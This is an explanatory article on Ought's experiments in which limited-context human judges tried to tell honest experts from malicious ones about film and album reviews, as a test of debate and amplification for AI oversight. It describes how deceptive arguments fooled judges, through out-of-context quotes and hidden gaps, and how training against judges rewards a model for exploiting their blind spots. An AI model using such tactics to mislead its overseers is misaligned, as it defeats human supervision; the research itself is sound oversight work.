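# Ought's factored evaluation experiments with honest and malicious experts

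## Can a judge who cannot read the text tell an honest expert from a malicious one?

Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, ran experiments in 2019 on how a person can supervise experts who know more than they do. Participants called judges chose between two answers to a question about a text they could not read in full. The answers came from two experts who had read the text, one of whom answered honestly while the other gave a wrong answer that sounded right. The judges could question both experts, but each judge saw only a few hundred characters, and different judges handled different parts of the problem. The work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, although all the participants were human.

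### Paying for advice that the buyer cannot check

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, introduced the problem in a June 2019 talk with the example of a person choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. The person can consult many experts, but suppose these experts care only about getting the highest score or payment for their answers. One advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because it pays for itself over ten years. The person cannot tell which answer is better. Waiting for the outcome may not help, since outcomes can be years away and hard to interpret. Checking all of the reasoning is also hard, because people consult experts for knowledge they lack.

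Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who gave money to Ought and sat on its board, put the question in general terms in 2019. A principal wants experts to work on hard problems, but the work is too complex for the principal to tell good from bad. Can the principal divide the evaluation into smaller pieces, give each piece to other experts, and use the same mechanism to motivate those experts to do good work too? Motivating them is most of the difficulty, because little would be left to solve if the principal could trust them. The scheme has to work even when an expert at any level may be trying to mislead, down to pieces small enough for an ordinary person to judge unaided.

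Christiano doubted that much of the economics literature on principals and agents would help, because its models usually let the principal eventually see the outcome, if only in part or at some cost. He thought institutions also rely on experts they already trust, a trusted person who can follow an expert's explanation, or results they can monitor. He knew of none that did well without at least one of these.

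AI developers may end up in this judge's position because of how they train models. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on something measurable, and Christiano argued that, in the best case, the result behaves like an expert with an incentive to score well. He therefore thought human experts were often a useful analogy for powerful AI systems. Using people was also practical, because the language models of 2019 could not sustain an open-ended argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed experiments made up entirely of people, some of them playing the parts meant for machines, so that weak models would not hold the research back. Ought took this approach, running experiments without machine learning (Evans, 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*) to learn whether certain proposals for training AI were viable.

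The analogy is weaker for the malicious expert. A contractor who plays the deceiver for a few hours a week is probably less dangerous than a model that training has pushed towards whatever fools the judge. Withstanding human deceivers is therefore an easier test for a scheme than withstanding such a model.

### Factored cognition, debate and iterated amplification

Factored cognition means solving a complex task by splitting it among workers who each have very little context. In 2018 Ought described the workers as "individual agents who don't know the big picture". The approach is appealing because small, self-contained pieces of thinking should be easier to check, and easier for a machine to learn, than one person's long train of thought.

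The term covers both factored generation, which splits up the work of producing an answer, and factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging an answer or argument that someone else produced. Ought illustrated the difference with a grammar exercise. In factored generation, a participant would list every noun in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant would choose the better of two proposed answers to the same exercise, "dog" and "cat".

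*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. Both agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The full case for an answer is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, far too big to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong, each steers the debate towards the points that favour it most, so the result on one path is evidence about the whole tree. The paper draws an analogy with complexity theory by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. By checking one agent's answer alone, this algorithm can settle problems in the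 class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

Iterated amplification is a proposal to train AI systems on answers built by a human who delegates subquestions to copies of the system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described it as building up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to the current model, M. In the simplest variant, developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the improved model back to the human, and repeat. Each round in effect adds a layer of assistants,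 so after n rounds the model should approximate a person directing n layers of them. The proposal works only if people can solve hard problems in small pieces, which researchers can test without a model.

### From splitting up answers to splitting up judgements

Ought began with factored generation. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds to contribute to a piece before moving on. According to Ought (2018), questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. In a looser experiment, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles, spending ten minutes each and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts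 on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence about splitting up work, since some of the participants could not have solved such puzzles alone either. Ought carried into its later designs the lesson that limiting how much people read and write seemed better than limiting their time, because time limits made them frantic.

Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019 and gave four reasons in its October 2019 progress update. One was that experts, or machine-learning systems trained in the ordinary way, may already be able to produce good answers. If so, Ought would not need to rebuild that ability out of small steps, provided somebody can tell which answers are good. Ought also expected that judging an answer would often be easier than producing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than filling one in.

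Another reason was the size of the trees. Any interesting task in factored generation needed an enormous number of subtasks. Ought had tried to address this by letting "oracles", participants with full information, answer the less revealing subquestions directly, so that everyone else could concentrate on the hard ones. It then considered letting an adversary choose which parts to expand, who would win wherever splitting the work failed. Ought observed that this design was already close to factored evaluation.

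The remaining reason concerned training. Factored generation produces demonstrations of good behaviour, but a model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly will depart from it, and the demonstration does not show which departures are harmless and which are serious. Factored evaluation can score anything the model might do. However, if the judges have a blind spot, training a model to win their approval rewards it for finding that blind spot, while training it to imitate creates no comparable incentive. The case for factored evaluation therefore depends on how well the judges resist someone who is actively looking for their weaknesses, which is why Ought put a malicious expert into the experiment. Ought expected practical systems to eventually combine both kinds of factoring, or to use something else that had the advantages of each.

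### How the game worked

Ought made an artificial gap in knowledge by letting the experts read a text and keeping it from the judge. The game that Ought described in October 2019 used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork and went as follows:

1. A judge receives a root question, for instance what the author of a review thinks of the album.
2. Two experts with access to the whole review each propose an answer. One expert is honest and the other malicious, and the judge does not know which is which.
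3. The judge can read at most 650 characters, too few to take in the review.
4. Before choosing an answer, the judge may put up to six questions to the experts.
5. Each of these questions opens a new game. The experts give two answers to it, and a different judge has to decide which one is honest, again with the option of asking questions.
6. A branch ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking anything further.

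The other rules depend on a rule that neither expert can lie about a quotation or its position in the text. Without some fact that both sides must accept, a judge would have only the experts' conflicting claims to go on. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debate using the example of a coin flip. Two agents cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it.

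Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions in a similar set-up with longer articles. The honest expert had to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. The malicious expert had to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but that anyone who had read the whole article would clearly see was wrong. This condition excludes questions on which careful readers could disagree. Only the malicious expert played for a reward. Ought relied on the honest experts "just doing the right thing", though it meant to reward them too eventually. The game therefore tested whether judges could recognise an honest answer, but not whether rewarding self-interested experts for winning the judges' approval would make them honest, which is what Christiano had asked.

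In the talk, Stuhlmüller walked through a branch that ends well. The article was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp, and the root question was whether the plan could have worked. One answer was that it had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have succeeded if military commanders had not opposed it. The two are about equally believable to someone who has never heard of the project. The judge asks for the best argument against the plan's feasibility, then asks how strong that argument is. A few levels down, the dispute has narrowed to whether the television programme *MythBusters*, which built a small boat from the material, doubted that it would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof, while the other quotes one in which the presenters doubt that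 anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. A judge who knows nothing about Habakkuk can settle this, and the answer is then used to judge the questions further up the tree.

It can also go wrong, as in this invented branch. A reviewer finds an album skilful but lifeless. In answer to the root question, the honest expert says the reviewer was disappointed, and the malicious expert says the reviewer admired it as the band's most assured record. The root judge asks whether the reviewer treats the album's polish as a strength. The malicious expert answers yes and quotes the line "every note sits exactly where it should". The honest expert answers no and quotes the next sentence, "I missed the wrong ones". In the review, this plainly means that the reviewer wanted a few mistakes. A second judge, who sees little besides the two short quotations, takes it to mean that the reviewer failed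 to notice any, and rules for the malicious expert. Given that ruling, the root judge reasonably decides that the reviewer admires the album.

Nobody in this example faked a quotation, and the root judge drew a sensible conclusion from the information supplied. The mistake happened one level down, over a five-word sentence, and the root judge received the verdict without the evidence behind it. The root judge has five questions left and could still find out the truth, but has no particular reason to doubt the subanswer. The honest expert can win reliably only if the judges get every subquestion that the root answer depends on right.

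### What Ought had learned by October 2019

Ought wanted to show that judges consistently choose the honest answer, even when the malicious expert is very strong or has many advantages. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together putting in over 150 hours a week, but Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably for reading comprehension. Its update gives no win rate, so readers cannot tell whether the judges did better than chance, or by how much. The update mainly lists the obstacles Ought encountered.

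The first difficulty was finding good strategies. Ought set the experiment up as a game, hoping that clear rules and feedback would help players discover which questions expose a liar. Players found some interesting tactics, but many worked only with these rules and Pitchfork reviews, and Ought needed methods that would work on other subjects. Its own staff also found such methods hard to devise. Ought came to think that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem for concentrated stretches.

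In "claim validation", one of four named strategies, the judge splits each expert's answer into distinct claims and has the experts supply evidence for each one and argue over whose evidence is better. This makes a vague answer easier to attack, though it would help less in a case like the invented one above, where the judge misreads the evidence itself. In "malicious credences", another of the four, the judge asks both experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of each answer are likely to mislead, and what evidence would help most. The malicious expert has no reason to reply truthfully, so any benefit must come from comparing the two sets of replies.

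Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always ask the experts how to choose between the two answers, and then follow the procedure they give. This leaves the hard thinking to people who have read the text, but the two experts can propose rival procedures, and a judge must then choose between them. In "factored justification", also from Saunders, the experts start by writing out a complete, layered argument for each answer in a standard format, and the judges check it. Ought thought that none of the four proposals was sufficient on its own, but that all of them contained ideas that could lead to something better.

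Human error was also a problem. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage and picked the wrong answer by accident, so a malicious expert could win without deceiving anyone. Ought therefore began looking into ensembling, which here meant giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. Some illustrative arithmetic shows why this looked necessary. If a judge errs one time in ten, and 42 judgements all have to be right, the chance of success is 0.9^42, or about 1%. With three judges per subtask and a majority vote, the error rate p becomes 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 2.8% for p = 0.1, and the chance of success rises to about 30%. The real odds are improved by the fact that many subanswers make no difference to the root. But voting removes only mistakes that people make independently, so it would not correct for a quotation that misleads most readers in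 the same way.

The 42 in that calculation comes from a real tree, which Ought offered as an extreme case. The tree grew to 42 subquestions, and 22 participants completed 195 assignments on it. After more than two months, no judge had chosen an answer to the root question. Ought had left factored generation partly because its trees were too big, and now it had the same problem. The rules make large trees hard to avoid. If every judge used all six questions, a tree would have 216 questions in its third layer and 1,296 in its fourth. Theorists are still working on the general problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that a brute-force debate over a tree of width q and depth d has to check q^d endpoints, and concludes that a better protocol should avoid looking at most of the tree.

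Ought tried to reduce the number of questions with a variant called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore just one path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers to everything off that path. A tree four layers deep then needs about four questions, where the full version could need more than 1,500. Debate relies on essentially the same shortcut, and in both cases a single path is good evidence about the whole tree only if the experts know where the decisive disagreement lies. An honest expert who steers towards the wrong branch, or concedes a false point that turns out to matter, can lose despite having the right answer. Ought's choice was still understandable, because a tree that is never finished gives no information about whether a strategy works.

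The live games were also so sprawling that when a judge chose wrongly, it was hard to tell whether the cause was a poor question, a careless reader, a clever lie or a flaw in the whole idea. Ought decided that its staff would design the strategies instead of leaving this to the players, and would test in small stages how well people carried them out, beginning with trees of a single layer. It also recruited a board of ten academics to review its experiments. The next experiment it reported, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, January 2020), dropped live questioning. Experts wrote short arguments about film reviews in advance, and each judge assessed one step without seeing the others.

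## How well did judging one step at a time separate true claims from false ones?

In the experiment it reported in January 2020, Ought used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. Some ways of combining the judges' opinions separated true claims from false ones better than chance. How much better depended heavily on the method, which the researchers chose after seeing the data.

### Claim trees and rebuttals

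In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen review in full and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and the researchers treated that opinion as the correct answer. The same expert then built a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the root claim and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added further quotes as rebuttals. These were meant to undermine particular steps, for instance by showing that a supporting quote meant something else in context.

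Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, the argument had several steps, and by design each judge saw only one of them.

Suppose the claim about gender relations rests on two subclaims (invented for this example): that the reviewer admires the heroine's independence, and that the reviewer enjoys seeing her husband mocked. Some judges would read the subclaim about the heroine, with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimate how likely it was to be true. Others would do the same for the subclaim about the husband. Other judges would see the root claim, both subclaims and any rebuttals, but not the quotes behind the subclaims. They would have to assume that the subclaims were true and estimate how likely this made the root claim. So no judge had to read the whole argument,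 although some people judged more than one step of the same tree.

Each judge read very little text. A depth-1 judge read up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals. A judge weighing subclaims against a root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, which gave depth 2 a slight advantage.

When a root claim was false, its author made the best case for it that real quotes allowed, and the rebutter argued for the truth. When a root claim was true, its author argued for the truth and the rebutter looked for quotes that would make a sound step look doubtful, so judges could not do well simply by siding with the rebuttals. Ought called the people in both roles "experts". Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, applied the labels "honest" and "malicious", which come from the 2019 game, when he summarized this experiment for the Alignment Newsletter.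 He wrote that the honest player writes the tree half the time, the malicious player writes it the other half, and whoever did not write it supplies the rebuttals.

### From credences to a verdict

At least four judges assessed each step, and each gave a credence from 0% to 100%. Ought turned these numbers into a verdict on the root claim as follows:

1. Take a chosen percentile of the credences for each step. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. (It lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest answer to the next one up.)
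2. Compare the result with a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a step at 17.5% fails.
3. Accept the root claim as true only if every step in its tree passes. A single failed step is enough to reject it.

Ought described the last rule as "weakest-link" semantics. The rule makes lying harder because a liar has to get every step past the judges, but it also makes long arguments for true claims more likely to fail. If each step of a sound argument independently has a 90% chance of passing, a four-step argument passes 66% of the time. If each step has an 80% chance, the argument passes 41% of the time.

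The rule also doesn't account for how doubt accumulates across steps. Three steps that each get a credence of 70% all clear a threshold of 50%, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 34%. Multiplying the credences would account for this, though it is hard to say whether that would have helped Ought's judges. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compared such rules in a setting where one AI model did mathematics and a second scored its steps. Multiplying the scores, taking the lowest and averaging them performed similarly. Because these results come from machines checking mathematics, they are at best weak evidence about people reading film criticism.

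### Why Ought cared most about precision

There are two ways for the procedure to go wrong. A false positive is a false root claim accepted as true, and a false negative is a true root claim rejected as false. Ought used three standard measures:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are in fact true.
- Recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepts.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, acceptances and rejections together, that are correct.

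Ought prioritized precision and tried to raise recall only once precision was high. A false positive means the judges accepted a false claim, which the scheme is supposed to prevent. A false negative means they rejected a true one, but someone can argue for it again with better evidence. Ought had already written in October 2019 that it had to prevent avoidable mistakes if it wanted to use such systems where the stakes were high.

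Precision is a limited measure because it depends on the share of claims that are true, which was about half in this experiment. The same error rates would give lower precision if most claims were false, as they might be if a malicious expert could submit unlimited claims.

### Results with the best settings

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analyzed only the 49 with at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all, each with a written explanation.

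At depth 0, where judges saw no evidence, their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, which is a little worse than chance. They therefore could not guess the answers from the wording of the claims or from what they knew about films.

For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. The table shows the results.

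| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Average steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

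The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought wrote that it restricted the analysis to 49. The two extra trees make little difference.

At depth 2, the judges' verdicts were right for 34 of 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.69. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have been right for 25 trees, or 0.51, because slightly more than half of the claims were false. The procedure was very cautious, accepting only 11 claims and rejecting 14 of the 24 true ones. It was good at keeping out false claims, accepting just one of 25, but that error rate is uncertain. Even if the settings had been fixed in advance, one error in 25 would be compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 20%.

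The share of claims that are true also affects precision. If only one claim in ten were true and the acceptance rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 claims the procedure would accept about 42 of the 100 true ones and 36 of the 900 false ones. Precision would drop from 0.91 to 0.54.

### Did the extra layer help?

In a depth-1 tree, judges read some quotes and rebuttals and decide in a single step whether the root claim is true, so the argument isn't divided among several people. To show that judgement can be split up, depth 2 therefore has to work at least as well as depth 1, and ideally better. Ought hoped eventually to use much deeper trees to judge claims about whole collections of books, and there would be no point in using them if the added layers didn't help.

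The experiment does not settle whether verdicts were more accurate at depth 1 or depth 2. With the fitted settings, they were right for 33 of 51 trees at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown a significant difference between the two depths, even though depth-2 judges had slightly more to read at one of their steps. A larger margin over the baseline at depth 2 would not be enough to show a difference. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against inferring a difference between two effects without comparing them directly. A direct comparison would be possible here, since the same reviews appear at both depths. It would count which version was right more often on the trees where the two versions led to different verdicts. Ought listed the cases where depth 1 differs from greater depths among the most interesting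 follow-up work.

The result can also be read as modestly encouraging. Splitting the argument into about four steps, with no one judging the whole, did not obviously make the verdicts worse, and the method could not work if it did.

### Judges disagreed about the same step

People who saw exactly the same claim and evidence often gave very different credences, contrary to Ought's expectation that combining several judges would make up for occasional mistakes.

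The judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average credence above 50%, even where the expert who wrote the claim thought it was false. They gave true claims higher credences than false ones. But the experts who wrote false claims thought them much more obviously false than the judges did, as one would expect if the judges lacked context that the experts had. Some true claims seemed true to everyone, but there was no false claim that everyone recognized as false.

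Ought did not simply average the credences because the averages were mostly above 50%, so averaging would have let more false claims through. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. The fitted setting for depth 2 was the 1st percentile, which with seven or eight judges per step is almost exactly the lowest credence anyone gave. The 49 depth-2 trees had about 32 judgments each, so in effect a claim was accepted only if none of those judgments was below about 23%. One careless or confused judge could therefore cause a true claim to be rejected. The rule also gets stricter as more people judge a step, because each additional judge might give a very low credence.

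When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings for each step, nine trees with false root claims had at least one step below 25%, compared with only one tree with a true root claim. The method is meant to find such weak steps. However, a rule that rejected only those ten trees would have accepted the other 16 false claims. Its accuracy would be 0.65, close to the fitted result, but its precision would be just 0.59.

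More recent evidence suggests that better ways of combining people's judgements help modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates between AI models about scientific and technological topics. In the data used for the comparison, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, majority votes among small groups 62.5%, and votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence 65.3%. These judges read whole debates instead of single steps, so the figures can't be applied to Ought's trees. But they suggest that a judge's confidence contains some useful information, which a percentile rule uses only crudely.

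### The result changes with the settings

The judges disagreed so much that small changes in how their answers were combined could reverse a verdict. If a step's four judges answer 30%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the step passes when the 25th percentile (52.5%) is compared with a threshold of 50%, but fails when the median (65%) is compared with a threshold of 75%. It also passes when the 1st percentile (30.9%) is compared with a threshold of 29%, but would fail that test if the most sceptical judge had answered 25% instead of 30%.

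Ought illustrated the problem with three settings for the depth-2 trees and reported the precision, recall and accuracy for each. The number of claims accepted in each setting can be calculated from these figures.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
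| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 |

Every row uses the same judgments. The top row alone suggests that false claims rarely get through, but in the other two rows, four in ten accepted claims were false. The result in the bottom row, which uses the median, is barely better than the result of rejecting every claim.

The middle row contains another discrepancy. A precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50 imply that judges accepted 12 true claims and 8 false ones, but Ought counted 9 false positives when it examined the errors in this setting. With 9, both precision and accuracy would be 0.57.

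Ought also plotted the results for the whole range of percentiles and thresholds. At depths 1 and 2, a range of settings gave above-chance accuracy, which is somewhat more convincing than a single lucky combination. But few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy.

### Could the result be luck?

With the fitted depth-2 setting, the judges' credences led to the claim being accepted in 11 of the 49 trees, and 10 of these claims were true. If acceptance had nothing to do with truth, the chance of at least 10 of the 11 being true would be about 0.002 by Fisher's exact test. Taken at face value, this would be strong evidence that the judges could tell true claims from false ones.

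This result cannot be taken at face value, because Ought chose the setting that worked best on these same trees. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. With enough combinations of percentile and threshold to try, some will look good by chance. The depth-0 column of the earlier table is an example. Those judges had no evidence and were guessing, yet Ought's search turned up a setting with perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55. That setting accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true. Two claims drawn at random would both be true almost a quarter of the time.

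The results are weaker at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. Ought used this setting to study the errors and plainly did not choose it for its high scores. Of the 20 claims accepted, 12 were true. The probability of getting at least that many by luck is about 0.16, or about 0.24 if there were really 9 false positives. Researchers would not normally treat either figure as evidence of an effect. This is not a clean test, because Ought also chose this percentile and threshold after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but decided that the set-up had changed too much for the comparison to be useful.

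The judges may still have done better than guessing. Half of the true claims passed at this setting, compared with about a third of the false ones, and an experiment with 49 trees could easily miss a real difference of that size. The 2,722 judgments don't make this sample larger, because many of them concern the same tree, with the same author and quotes, so they are not independent tests of whether the method separates true root claims from false ones. Makin and Orban de Xivry list this kind of overcounting as a common mistake. A fair test would fix the percentile and threshold first and then apply them to new trees.

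In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah advised against reading too much into the low accuracy, because judges might do better on subjects with clearer answers than film reviews. That is plausible, since reviewers often use irony or imply an opinion without stating it. Ought went back through the trees to find out why particular verdicts were wrong, since that determines whether the problem came from the reviews or the method.

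## Where did misleading arguments get past the judges?

To find out why verdicts went wrong, Ought examined the errors at one setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false positives and 12 false negatives among the 49 depth-2 trees. The table lists what Ought thought caused the false positives and how it proposed to prevent them. Most trees had more than one cause.

| Cause of the false positive | Trees (of 9) | Proposed remedy |
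|---|---|---|
| Key evidence was missing and the judges did not notice | 8 | Let rebutters make claims as well as quote; instruct and train judges better |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | More practice and feedback; simpler steps, which means larger trees |
| Quotes were ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Let rebutters make claims; train participants on figurative language |
| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 | Have several people review the root claim before anyone builds the tree |
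| The rebutter chose poor quotes | 2 | Quality control for rebuttals |

Seven of the nine trees had both missing evidence and complex steps, so it is hard to separate the two as causes. A judge who has a lot to weigh in one step is also more likely to overlook missing evidence. Ought listed no other kind of cause in five of the trees.

The judges may not have erred in the three trees whose root claims were not clearly false. The "correct" answer was one expert's opinion, and Ought was less sure of it on a second look.

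Ought worked out the causes afterwards, knowing the answers, and reported them only for trees the judges got wrong. If most of the trees the judges got right also contained complex steps, complexity would explain little. The counts are therefore more useful for suggesting causes than for measuring their effects.

### Quotes that mislead without their context

Many claims had the same structure. A short quote strongly supported a false claim, but the rest of the review cancelled that support. Ought expressed this with probabilities, where S is the false claim, q is the quote and t is the full text of the review:

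P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who sees only the quote should think the claim is probably true, even though the whole review should make them think it very unlikely. The rebutter has 200 characters to convince the judge that the claim is very unlikely. According to Ought, a quote of about 300 characters would sometimes have been enough. In other cases, the relevant context was spread over the whole review, which might run to 5,000 characters.

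Ought's example is the claim, slightly simplified, that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The two supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". Both fit teenagers, but they also fit immature adults in their twenties, which is what the reviewer meant. Various remarks in the review suggest the characters are older, but Ought found these remarks hard to condense into a short quote.

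The quotes match Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, a film about an anarchist group and the woman sent to spy on it. (Ought described its sample as Roger Ebert's reviews, but his website also publishes other critics.) In the review, the line about rich kids describes a cliché about activists that Vishnevetsky accuses the film of falling back on, and doesn't refer to their age. He also describes one member of the group as "a Stanford-trained former aid worker". That phrase is only 36 characters long, so a rebuttal could have quoted it and still had plenty of room to show that the man belonged to the group. The rebutter may have had better material than Ought's explanation suggests, although the original claim could have been harder to answer than the simplified one. A judge would still have had to infer from one graduate that the others were not at school.

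The more thinly the contrary evidence is spread through a review, the less a short quote from it can lower a judge's confidence, even when the review as a whole clearly contradicts the claim. Suppose the supporting quote leaves a judge at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the claim. Lowering that to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, takes evidence that changes the odds by a factor of 27. If the review supplies this through three independent, equally strong details, each changes the odds by a factor of 3, and a rebuttal with room for only one leaves the judge at 50%, exactly on Ought's threshold. If it takes six such details to reach 10%, quoting one leaves the judge at about 63%, and the step passes.

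### A gap that no quote can point to

Ought's other example of a false positive is the claim that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It rested on four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
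- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Together, these seem to support the root claim, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. According to Ought, the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic take on history. Someone can be excited about that, and mention the political statement, without being glad about the statement itself.

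Splitting up the argument did not expose this mistake. The judge of the top step was told to assume that all four subclaims were true, and the judges of the subclaims never saw the root claim. The error was in the step from the subclaims to the root claim, and the only clue to it was something the subclaims left out. A rebutter who noticed the omission could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the reviewer had no reason to write about it.

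Ought does not name the film, but the details fit Ebert's 1994 review of *To Live*, which follows a Chinese family from the 1940s to the Cultural Revolution. If this is the right review, it contained evidence the rebutter could use. Ebert wrote that the director "stands apart from all the political currents", which casts some doubt on the idea that Ebert was celebrating a political message. But the judge would have had to work out the quote's relevance without help.

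People also overlook missing evidence when nobody is trying to deceive them. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read arguments on both sides, and others read only the arguments for merging or only those against. Those who read one side rated the adequacy of their information as highly as those who read both, and they were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). About 55% of those who read both sides favoured merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

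Ought's judges were better off because they could read rebuttals. But a rebuttal that doesn't identify what is missing leaves them much like Gehlbach's half-informed readers. When some of those readers later got the missing arguments, they became less confident, and as a group they favoured merging about as often as the fully informed group. This suggests that judges can use missing evidence if someone can supply it.

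### Why the judges rejected true claims

Ought listed causes for 11 of the 12 false negatives. Many were ordinary mistakes by the people who built the trees.

| Cause of the false negative | Trees (of 12) | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tree's author made a mistake, such as weak evidence, a poorly defined claim or an overly specific subclaim | 8 | Have more people build or review the tree |
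| The evidence was ambiguous or indirect, so a small tree could not be convincing | 6 | Deeper trees |
| It was unclear whether the root claim was true | 5 | Have more people review the root claim |

An author's mistake in a single step can make the whole tree fail. If a subclaim is slightly more specific than its quotes justify, a careful judge will mark it down, and the procedure will reject the root claim even though the root claim did not need that much detail.

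Indirect evidence is a more basic problem. Ought gave the example of a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a man revving a smoky pickup truck, and has a stranger spoil the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but a judge who sees only one or two of its sentences has little reason to believe that the reviewer liked the film.

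Still, indirect evidence was the sole listed cause for only one of the 11 trees. In the other trees with this problem, the author had also made a mistake. Better-built trees might therefore have rescued several true claims without being deeper.

### Would the remedies work?

Ought had not tried any of these remedies and wrote that it could not be confident they would work. It had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, shortly before publishing these results.

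Letting rebutters make claims is the most direct way to address the misleading argument about the film banned in China. A rebutter could then write that none of the subclaims shows what the reviewer was glad about. But when the root claim is true, the rebutter is arguing for the wrong side and could use the same freedom to invent plausible objections to sound steps. Ought's version would therefore give each rebuttal supporting quotes and its own rebuttal, which makes the tree larger.

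Later work with AI critics gives this idea some support. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models trained to write critiques of summaries. William Saunders had also led the Ought study. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries written by people. But the AI critics were meant to find flaws, so the result does not show how people would cope with a critic who attacks good work.

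Better instructions might help judges notice gaps. Research summarized in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* suggests that people tend to rely on the information presented to them, and that alerting them to possible omissions can correct this. However, a general warning may also lead judges to reject more true claims, because almost any argument made of a few short quotes leaves something out.

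Quality control would mainly improve the experiment. If several people check that a root claim is clearly true or clearly false, the researchers can be more confident about which verdicts are wrong. It would help less in real use, where nobody would know the right answer in advance and a malicious expert would not submit a misleading argument for correction.

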